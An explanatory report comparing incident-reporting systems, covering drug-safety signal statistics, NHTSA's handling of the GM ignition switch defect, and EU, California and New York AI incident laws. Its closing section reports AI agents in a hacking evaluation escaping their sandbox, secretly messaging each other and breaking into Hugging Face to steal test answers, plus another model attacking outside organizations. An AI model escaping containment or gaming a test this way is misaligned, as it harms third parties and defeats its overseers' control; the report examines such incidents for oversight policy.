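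### When monitoring data becomes evaluation

Lin and colleagues argue that people often use data collected for monitoring or compliance as if it were designed for comparing systems. They say such a comparison can be invalid because of the outcome measured (which they call *construct*), *exposure*, driving conditions (*domain*) or the way events reach the record (*capture*). They add *governance*, because the company being judged may control the data or choose the comparison.

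As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which researchers first state their claim and then specify the evidence it requires on each point. They do not test the concept on data, but the studies above provide a test.

| Study | Type of result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | Circumstances | Exposure: no mileage to support the claim about Jaguars |
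| Li and colleagues | Circumstances, and causes on the human side | Construct: human drivers' errors reveal little about the automated car's ability |
| Wiacek and Espeland | Circumstances and possible failure classes | None of the five, because they make no safety claims |
| Jang | Crash mix compared with human drivers | Capture: the police and the Order record different crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | Risk compared with human drivers | Domain: Waymo drove in only part of each area |
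| Kusano and colleagues | Risk compared with human drivers | Governance: Waymo assessed its own cars |

The argument is a strong objection to Palit and colleagues' claim about Jaguars, which would have failed if they had considered mileage. It is a weaker objection to Jang, who avoided the exposure problem by making no claim about rates and tested how much the results depended on which crashes were included. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use, but could not match the remaining roads exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes.

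Lin and colleagues do not think a company's involvement invalidates a study, since the company often has the only adequate data. They recommend transparent methods and independent replication. Teoh and colleagues partly provide such a replication for Waymo, but they had to use the company's own mileage data.

Researchers can also make the opposite of the mistake Lin and colleagues describe, by looking for failures in data cleaned for evaluation. They would do better to return to the original filings, remove only true duplicates, and keep the parking-lot crashes and minor scrapes.

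## Statistical screening of reports in drug and vehicle safety

After sorting crash reports into groups, an analyst has to decide which groups are large enough to deserve attention. Drug regulators face the same problem with far more reports. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects, but nobody reports the patients who took a drug without trouble. Regulators therefore can't calculate how often a side effect occurs, so they screen for problems with methods that need only the reports.

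Two of the main databases of drug safety reports are the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global collection. Analysts search them for *signals*, which the WHO defines as reported information on a possible causal relationship between a drug and an adverse event, according to *Neurological Adverse Events Associated with the Use of Janus Kinase Inhibitors*. A signal justifies further evaluation but does not establish that the drug caused the event.

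### Comparing shares of reports

Screening usually starts with a two-by-two table. In this invented example, a regulator has 2,000 crash reports and wants to know whether maker X's vehicles have a problem with barriers.

| | Barrier collisions | All other crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker X | *a* = 24 | *b* = 176 | 200 |
| All other makers | *c* = 36 | *d* = 1,764 | 1,800 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

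The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the event's share of one maker's reports divided by its share of everyone else's:

*PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.12 / 0.02 = 6*

The share of barrier collisions is six times as large in X's reports as in the others', though chance could account for part of the difference. To get a 95% confidence interval, analysts divide and multiply this ratio by exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*))). That factor is about 1.64 here, so the interval runs from 3.7 to 9.8.

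The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

*ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (24 / 176) / (36 / 1,764) = 6.7*

For rare events the two ratios are nearly equal, but the odds ratio makes it easier to see why the method doesn't need mileage. If X's cars drove twice as far, *a* and *b* would both double and the ratio would stay the same. It would also stay the same if X reported only half of its crashes of every kind, because *a* and *b* would both halve, or if every maker missed half of its barrier collisions, because *a* and *c* would both halve.

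The ratio is biased when under-reporting depends on the combination of maker and crash type. For example, Tesla's telemetry detects crashes in which an air bag deploys more reliably than other crashes, so they could look disproportionately common in Teslas even if they were not.

### Shrinking small numbers

The *information component* (IC) compares the number of reports with the number one would expect if the maker and the type of crash were unrelated. Barrier collisions are 60 of the 2,000 reports, or 3%, so among X's 200 reports one would expect six. X has 24, and the IC is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

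*IC = log₂(24 / 6) = 2*

Each extra point on this scale means the ratio doubles. But a ratio of 4 can also come from a single report where 0.25 were expected, which is very weak evidence. Bayesian methods deal with this by *shrinkage*. They start by assuming that nothing unusual is going on and move away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. This lowers X's score only from 2 to 1.9 (log₂(24.5 / 6.5)), but lowers the single report's score from 2 to 1 (log₂(1.5 / 0.75)). A more elaborate method, the *multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker*, uses the whole database to estimate how strongly to shrink the scores.

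Analysts then apply thresholds. For example, *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility* requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, and lower limits above 1 for the ROR and above 0 for the IC. It also sets a threshold for the gamma Poisson method. Maker X easily meets the first group of thresholds, with a chi-squared statistic of about 62.

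### Duplicates, publicity and masking

Suppose 12 of X's 24 barrier reports are duplicates. Without them, X has 12 barrier collisions among 188 reports, or 6.4%, and the PRR falls from 6 to 3.2. X would still meet the thresholds, but a weaker signal might not. When there are few reports, duplicates can also create a false signal. Before NHTSA cut back on duplicate reports under the Order in 2025, a single collision could have produced the minimum of three reports.

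Publicity also distorts the ratios. After news coverage of a side effect, doctors and patients report cases they would previously have ignored, so the ratio rises even though the drug is no more dangerous. Car owners probably react in the same way. NHTSA complaints rose from about 50,000 in 2013 to nearly 78,000 in 2014, the year General Motors (GM) recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, according to DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). News coverage should affect mandatory reports less, but it can still affect them, since a company without good telemetry may learn of a crash from the press.

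In *masking*, one product's reports hide a problem in another. Suppose maker Y filed 1,500 of the other 1,800 reports in the example, and 180 of those (12%) were barrier collisions, compared with six of the remaining 300 (2%). X's share is still 12%, but the share for all other makers is now 10.3%, so X's PRR drops from 6 to about 1.2. The test no longer flags X, although both makers have the same problem. Leaving Y out of the comparison brings the ratio back to 6.

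The choice of comparison group can therefore determine the result. *A risk of serious anaphylatic reactions to asthma biologics* studies asthma drugs that are monoclonal antibodies, a class well known to cause severe allergic reactions. The paper compares each drug with all other drugs and, separately, with other monoclonal antibodies only. The first comparison can reveal a problem that the whole class shares, and the second can reveal a drug that is worse than the rest of the class.

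Even a large ratio from clean data does not identify a cause. Maker X's cars may have faulty software, or they may visit more gated parking lots. Maker X could also have very few crashes of other kinds, which would inflate the ratio. *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility* therefore uses its ratios to generate hypotheses, not to estimate how often an effect occurs or how drugs compare in risk.

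### How well the methods perform

Researchers test a method on two lists, one of drug effects known to be real and one of drug-effect pairs with no known link. The method's *sensitivity* is the share of real effects it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of unrelated pairs it leaves unflagged. *Comparative real-world safety profiles of caspofungin, micafungin, and anidulafungin* reports that the simple ratios have high sensitivity and low specificity, and that the Bayesian IC has lower sensitivity. *Safety of tildrakizumab* likewise reports that the ratios detect effects earlier and the Bayesian methods raise fewer false alarms. Part of this difference comes from the thresholds. An analyst who required a PRR of 4 instead of 2 would also get fewer false alarms and miss more real effects.

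Some studies count a signal only if several methods agree; *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* requires all four of the methods above. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but adds less confirmation than it seems to, because all four methods use the same table. If duplicates or publicity inflated *a*, all four scores would rise.

Good reference lists are also hard to find. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* tested signals from patients' forum posts against signals from VigiBase, but agreement between two databases does not show that either is right. *Enhancing antidepressant safety surveillance* compared spontaneous reports with health insurance claims, which are a more independent check because they record illnesses whether or not anyone suspects a drug.

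Even a good method produces many false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 combinations of product and event, of which 20 are real problems, using a method with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The method would correctly flag 16 combinations and wrongly flag 98, so about six in seven flags would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if an expert can dismiss a false flag in an hour, but not if each one requires months of engineering work.

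### One dominant company and monthly software

These methods suit a database with thousands of drugs, none of which accounts for much of the total. In the Order's files, by contrast, Waymo accounted for at least 79% of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, by Jang's count. Because the IC's expected number includes a company's own reports, Waymo's ratio of observed to expected reports could not exceed 1.27 (1 / 0.79), even if no other company hit a barrier. The PRR has no such limit, but it would mostly compare Waymo with Cruise, which had braking faults of its own and no longer operates.

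Changes in the reporting rules can also distort these shares. If half of maker X's 200 reports had been minor crashes of the kind that NHTSA exempted in June 2025, dropping them would double the share of barrier collisions from 12% to 24%, even if the cars drove no differently. Analysts should therefore remove such crashes from the older reports before comparing shares across that date.

It makes more sense to compare a company like Waymo with itself. NHTSA can see the software version in each report, and if it also has the mileage, it can calculate a rate for each version. But a version may not be in use long enough to show whether it changed the rate. Suppose a fleet averages four barrier collisions a month, then installs an update that engineers expect to halve that number, and has two the next month. Even if the update did nothing, the fleet would have about a 24% chance of two or fewer.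 If the lower rate continued for six months, giving 12 collisions instead of the expected 24, the probability of so few by chance would be below 1%. By then, a company that updates its software monthly would have released several newer versions.

Pooling several versions solves this only if the relevant code stayed the same, and the regulator would have to ask the company whether it did. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An analyst who checked 20 types of crash every month, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each check, would get about 12 false alarms a year.

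Shrinkage and the removal of duplicates work as well for reports under the Order as for drug reports, and comparisons between companies may be useful for Level 2 systems if analysts adjust for Tesla's dominance and telemetry. But for a rare failure with a recognizable description, reading the narratives will usually be faster than waiting for a statistically significant ratio. NHTSA, for example, recognized what Waymo's collisions with chains and gates had in common without needing a statistical test.

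### NHTSA's early warning reports

NHTSA has its own long experience of statistical screening. In 2000, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which led NHTSA to require *early warning reports* from manufacturers. Those selling at least 5,000 light vehicles a year file the full set every quarter, and it contains two very different kinds of data:

- **Counts** of warranty claims, property damage claims, consumer complaints and field reports, by model and component. NHTSA cannot trace a count to a particular car or incident without asking the manufacturer.
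- **Individual incidents**, including every claim or notice of a death or injury that blames a defect, and copies of *field reports*, in which a manufacturer's staff or representatives describe a failure. Manufacturers do not have to send copies of dealers' field reports.

In 2015, NHTSA ran four statistical tests on the counts and used a text filter to pick out field reports worth reading. Outside statisticians who reviewed this work for DOT OIG approved of using several tests, but found that NHTSA had not worked out what results to expect if there were no defects, so it could not distinguish a real problem from random variation. The staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics. One test gave different results on different runs, and managers did not see this as a problem, although the test's developer said that identical data in the same order should always produce the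 same result.

The data also had problems. The regulations had 24 codes for vehicle systems and conditions, while an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A manufacturer could file a fault in an air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system, and NHTSA's staff did not advise manufacturers on which code to choose. The staff also said that some manufacturers wrote phrases such as "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire".

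NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it for these reports. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company disclosed the omission in 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file the required data for ten years, and NHTSA knew almost from the start.

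### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The recall eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

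Between 2003 and early 2014, NHTSA received 9,266 consumer complaints about the recalled models, and GM sent it about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports. Most of these complaints and reports had nothing to do with the switch, but some described the defect almost exactly. In June 2005, a woman whose Cobalt had shut off three times on the road sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. She wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," after a service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting her keychain with his knee.

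#### One defect under many codes

The most useful documents were scattered across the database.

| Document | What it described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | Unknown or other; headlight switch |
| GM field report, March 2005 | A Cobalt stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
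| GM service bulletin, on file from February 2007 | The key could turn by accident and cut off electrical systems | Steering |
| GM field report, May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice turned off when the driver's knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| GM report on a fatal Cobalt crash, 2007 | A state trooper linked the ignition switch to the air bags' failure | None of the listed systems |

NHTSA's contractors miscoded the complaint, and GM chose the other codes. A two-by-two table for any one of these codes would have left out most of the documents. Searching the text for "key" and "knee" might have helped, but better statistics would not have.

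#### What NHTSA's staff missed

All complaints first went to one screener, who had about 330 a day to read and spent half of each day on other work. If that left four hours, each complaint got about 44 seconds. The screener normally forwarded 10% to specialists. In 2013, specialists had to start recording the reasons for their decisions. Between then and the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected cars, and the screener forwarded only 27. Eleven of the 27 alleged that the front air bags had failed to deploy, but the specialists saw no trend worth pursuing or considered the hazard minimal.

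NHTSA missed other evidence because its text filter could not read .docx files, the format in which GM began sending most of its documents in 2012. From then until the end of 2013, GM sent 13 field reports on Cobalt air bags that may have involved the switch. NHTSA's staff read one of them before the recall and noticed only afterward that the filter had skipped the others.

The clearest warning came from the Wisconsin trooper in the last row of the table. In a February 2007 report on the fatal crash, the trooper concluded that the ignition switch appeared to have been in the accessory position, which kept the air bags from deploying. The trooper had found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt ignitions turning off while driving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or ignition. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report that year, and neither noted the link. One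 of them, an air bag investigator, saw that the car's data recorder also showed the accessory position, but attributed the air bags' failure to deploy to the delay between the first and last impacts.

In September 2007, an NHTSA screener proposed investigating air bag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. In November, a panel rejected the proposal without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. The air bag investigator had also argued that the two cars had about the same rate of air bag complaints as similar models.

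That comparison was statistically sensible but used the wrong group of incidents. Air bags are designed not to deploy in some crashes, so the complaints mixed a dangerous defect with normal operation. The count also left out the engine stalls, which had the same cause. Comparing death and injury reports might have led to a different conclusion. When NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries.

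NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted to follow up on the 2007 proposal, calling it "one we want to jump on". The screener assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. In 2010, another screener considered reviving the proposal but decided against it because the rate of complaints was falling.

#### How much was GM's fault

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA told Congress that it had reviewed the data more than once without finding enough evidence to open an investigation, and that GM had critical information that would have helped. GM had known of problems with the ignition switch as early as 2002, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*. When NHTSA asked about crashes in which air bags had failed, GM provided little information and invoked legal privilege. In its own 2015 review, summarized by Automotive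 Fleet, NHTSA admitted that it did not challenge GM's response.

GM's silence made the defect harder to find, but it doesn't explain why NHTSA overlooked a police report that already contained the answer. According to the National Law Review, NHTSA did not realize that the air bags had no power when the switch was in the accessory position. Stalled engines and failed air bags therefore looked like separate problems, and more reports of either would not necessarily have led the agency to connect them.

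### Rerunning the complaints through a statistical test

Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, tested whether an automatic screen of consumer complaints could have flagged the cars earlier. Their method resembles the PRR and is meant to compare how often owners complain about a component of one model with how often they complain about that component in general. (The formula in the paper divides by the total for the component instead of the total for the model, which is probably a misprint.) The method then multiplies the standardized difference by the logarithm of the number of complaints. Like shrinkage, this lowers scores based on few complaints, and a single complaint scores zero. The system flags a model when its average score over 180 days is high.

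The screen flagged 19 of the 24 recalled models before their recalls, by an average of 7.4 years. It flagged the Saturn Ion in May 2004 and the Cobalt in June 2006, the latter from just 29 complaints in 12 months. It flagged the remaining five models only after their recalls, when publicity may have prompted more owners to complain.

These results are weaker than they appear because the researchers knew what to search for. They took the flags for electrical problems in the recalled models and kept those whose summaries contained the word "ignition". Some of these flags may concern other faults. The earliest flag began more than 16 years before the recall, well before GM is known to have been aware of the defect.

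The system produced 15,490 flags from NHTSA's complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about 530 a year. They lasted 798 days on average, so more than 1,100 would have been open at any given time. NHTSA opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021. Jones and colleagues say they do not know how many of the flags are false alarms. The screen would have flagged the Cobalt in 2006, but someone would still have had to pick it out from the other flags and work out why a car that stalled also had air bags that did not work.

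### What later audits found

DOT OIG made 17 recommendations in 2015, and NHTSA accepted all of them. NHTSA had completed 12 by November 2016, according to a letter from DOT OIG (2016) to the Senate. It had given manufacturers a template for field reports, let consumers attach documents to their complaints, and required supervisors to reassign the issues a departing screener had been monitoring. It had also introduced the risk matrices that investigators still use.

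Three of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the statistical tests. DOT OIG had asked NHTSA to work out which test scores were statistically significant. NHTSA concluded that its early warning data could not support such a standard. DOT OIG asked for the basis of that conclusion and accepted that the recommendation might not be feasible if the conclusion was valid.

A later audit, DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that NHTSA had reorganized its defects office by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system, which should make it easier to connect an ignition fault with an air bag fault. The staff of its main divisions had also grown from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. But the number of investigations had hardly changed, and the preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 in the audit's sample had been open for an average of 617 days,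 about five times the target.

Some of the old weaknesses remained. Of 182 possible defects under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including some involving fires and fuel leaks. The auditors followed ten of the highest-scoring issues. Eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them, including three rated red on the risk matrix, and had not opened an investigation into any of the five. Records were still scattered across separate databases for each of the five investigative divisions, a temporary measure that was supposed to last six months but lasted nearly six years. In one case NHTSA held off on an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act, but four months later the manufacturer could not recall discussing the problem.

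NHTSA fully accepted 10 of the audit's 12 recommendations, but it is unclear how many it has since carried out. The inspector general issued no new audits of the agency between October 2025 and March 2026, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

In its 2023 report to Congress, *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data*, NHTSA said that counts of complaints and field reports were the least effective part of its early warning system and a heavy burden on manufacturers, while reports of individual incidents were the most likely to reveal a defect early. Even warranty counts could be misleading. When a manufacturer invited owners in for a free repair, the resulting claims often triggered NHTSA's test for unusual failures, although they mainly reflected owners' responses to the invitation.

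The agency proposed collecting more individual reports, collecting them monthly instead of quarterly, and limiting counts to warranty claims. It also wanted manufacturers to submit a list every two months of the possible safety problems they were evaluating internally, and to follow clear rules for reporting remote software updates, which they had been reporting inconsistently. The list of internal evaluations would probably have helped most in the GM case, if GM had included the switch.

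In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into burns from side air bags based on eight owners' complaints and four early warning reports of death or injury. These twelve individual accounts of the same unusual injury were enough without a statistical test of the counts. Manufacturers still filed early warning reports quarterly that year.

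## Incident reporting laws for frontier and high-risk AI

NHTSA concluded that individual accounts of failures were more useful than counts. The new AI laws also require individual accounts, but mostly of events that have already caused serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws covering *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose models.

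### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The other covers the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. (The Act leaves cars mostly to EU vehicle law.) Both duties apply to a *serious incident*. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

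- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

**High-risk systems.** The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

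The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, whereas the Order does not require companies to find out more about a crash. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is sensible for software because an update can remove the behavior that investigators need to reproduce.

The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the final version. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, malfunctions can include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, but providers must report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* adds that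 a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and large in scale. So a provider probably would not have to report that its software had rejected one applicant because of her name, even though the rejection could be the first evidence of a fault affecting thousands of people. It is unclear whether the Commission has finished the guidance.

Failing to report can cost a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). But a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, so regulators should not expect mandatory reports under Article 73 yet.

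Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't set a number of days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other large developers signed in 2025, allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

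The code requires much more detail than most incident laws, including the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. Signatories must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that they must also consider near misses when identifying risks and reassessing their safety frameworks. But they do not have to report each one, so a developer may have good evidence of a recurring failure that the AI Office never sees.

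### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition, which has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
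- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

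A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Counsel Stack lists only four items that the report must include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could comply without naming the model's version or mentioning that the same thing had happened before.

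The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state can share them with the federal government and others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year. This will show roughly how many incidents there were, but outsiders probably won't be able to tell whether two of them had the same cause. It is also unclear whether any developer has filed a report yet.

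Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The best-known allegation so far concerns a different duty: the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

California also requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their AI models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could learn of a danger from these summaries before anyone is hurt. But they contain a developer's judgment of its risks and may not record what has gone wrong.

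New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the deadline is 24 hours for imminent dangers and that a new state office will publish annual reports. Developers must supply the same four items as in California, according to IRMI. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

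The new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules. If those rules can specify what reports must contain, this power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a fast report containing only a short statement is of limited use.

### The laws compared with the Order

| | The Order | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
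|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 2021 | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes, with EU enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| **Trigger** | Crash with automation on within the previous 30 seconds, plus outcome tests | Serious harm linked to the system | Serious harm linked to the model | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Same as California |
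| **Deadline** | 5 days or monthly | 2, 10 or 15 days | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| **Recipient** | NHTSA | National authorities | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| **Content** | Coded form and narrative | Not listed in the article | Events, model, root cause and response | Four brief items | Four brief items |
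| **Public access** | Individual reports, with up to three fields withheld | None required | None required | Anonymized annual summary | Annual report |
| **Maximum penalty** | $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Reports so far** | Thousands | None due | At least one | Not public | None due |
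| **Low-severity events** | Yes for ADS, few for Level 2 | No | No | No | No |
| **Updates** | Required for five-day reports | Required if the first report is incomplete | Required until resolved | Optional | Not among the four items |
| **Software version** | Yes | Not specified | Model involved | No | No |
| **Exposure** | No | No | No | No | No |

The Order also differs from the AI laws in how much a company has to know before it reports. For each crash, a carmaker only has to determine whether its software was on, not whether the software caused the crash. An AI developer has to judge whether its model led to a harm, or whether an episode of deception increased the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that is slow to investigate can therefore remain unsure whether it has anything to report.

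The high thresholds partly reflect the laws' purposes. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a mechanism for tracking and addressing "severe or high-risk events", which is closer to emergency reporting than to a system for finding defects. The EU's aim is broader: according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), Article 73 is meant to help detect risks early. A threshold of serious harm is poorly suited to that aim.

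### How many reports each threshold might produce

Suppose frontier developers have 1,000 incidents a year in which an *AI agent*, a model that can take actions by itself, exceeds its authorized limits. Ten faults cause 100 incidents each. Of these incidents, 10% damage an outsider's property or computer systems, 1% cause serious harm as the EU defines it, and 0.1% kill or injure someone. Developers notice 80% of incidents and report 90% of the qualifying ones they notice, so 72% of qualifying incidents reach the regulator.

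| What developers must report | Reports a year | Reports per fault | Chance of two or more reports of a given fault in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 720 | 72 | Almost 100% |
| Any damage to an outsider | 72 | 7.2 | 99% |
| Serious harm | 7.2 | 0.72 | 16% |
| Death or bodily injury | 0.72 | 0.072 | 0.2% |

(The last column assumes that incidents occur independently.)

The second row is closest to the Order, the third to EU law and the fourth to most of the state definition. NHTSA knew of seven collisions with chains and gates when it opened its Waymo investigation. A regulator would need about a year to collect seven reports of one fault under the second rule, 10 years under the third and 97 under the fourth, by which time the model would be long obsolete.

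These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The states may receive more reports than the last row suggests, because their deception category does not require harm. A regulator also does not always need a pattern, since one full account of the Cruise dragging was enough to reveal a serious fault. But if a law produces few reports, each one needs to be detailed. The EU's code requires that detail, while California and New York will receive few reports, and those reports will be brief.

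### AI agents that escaped from tests

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the break-in came from its own test of how well two models could hack with some safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to stay in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

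The flaw was in Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages. OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier times the agents misused it. In May, they used it to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue.

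These episodes look like the small failures that a good reporting system should collect, but a report probably would not have prevented the breach. On the Order's monthly schedule, a regulator would have heard about the May episode by June 15 and the outage by August 15, a month after Hugging Face announced the breach. The only early report would have been about agents sending each other messages. OpenAI had the details of both episodes, and Sabin (2026) found in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

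Two other cases came to light that summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in May, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents posted roughly 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, an openly editable German wiki for programmers.

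#### Under the state laws

Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and it has three conditions:

1. **The model deceived its developer.** The agents got around restrictions and used stolen answers, but it was unclear from the public account whether they had tried to hide this.
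2. **The deception did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.** This is probably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and did not expect an attack on a real company.
3. **The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was so far from the deaths or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

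They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The third condition may be easier to satisfy than they suggest, since SB 53 lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise reporting, but a developer could also reasonably argue that it didn't have to, which is enough to make the data unreliable.

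Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the law's failure to cover the breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

#### Under EU law

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not cover similar incidents in future. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to a model it used only internally.

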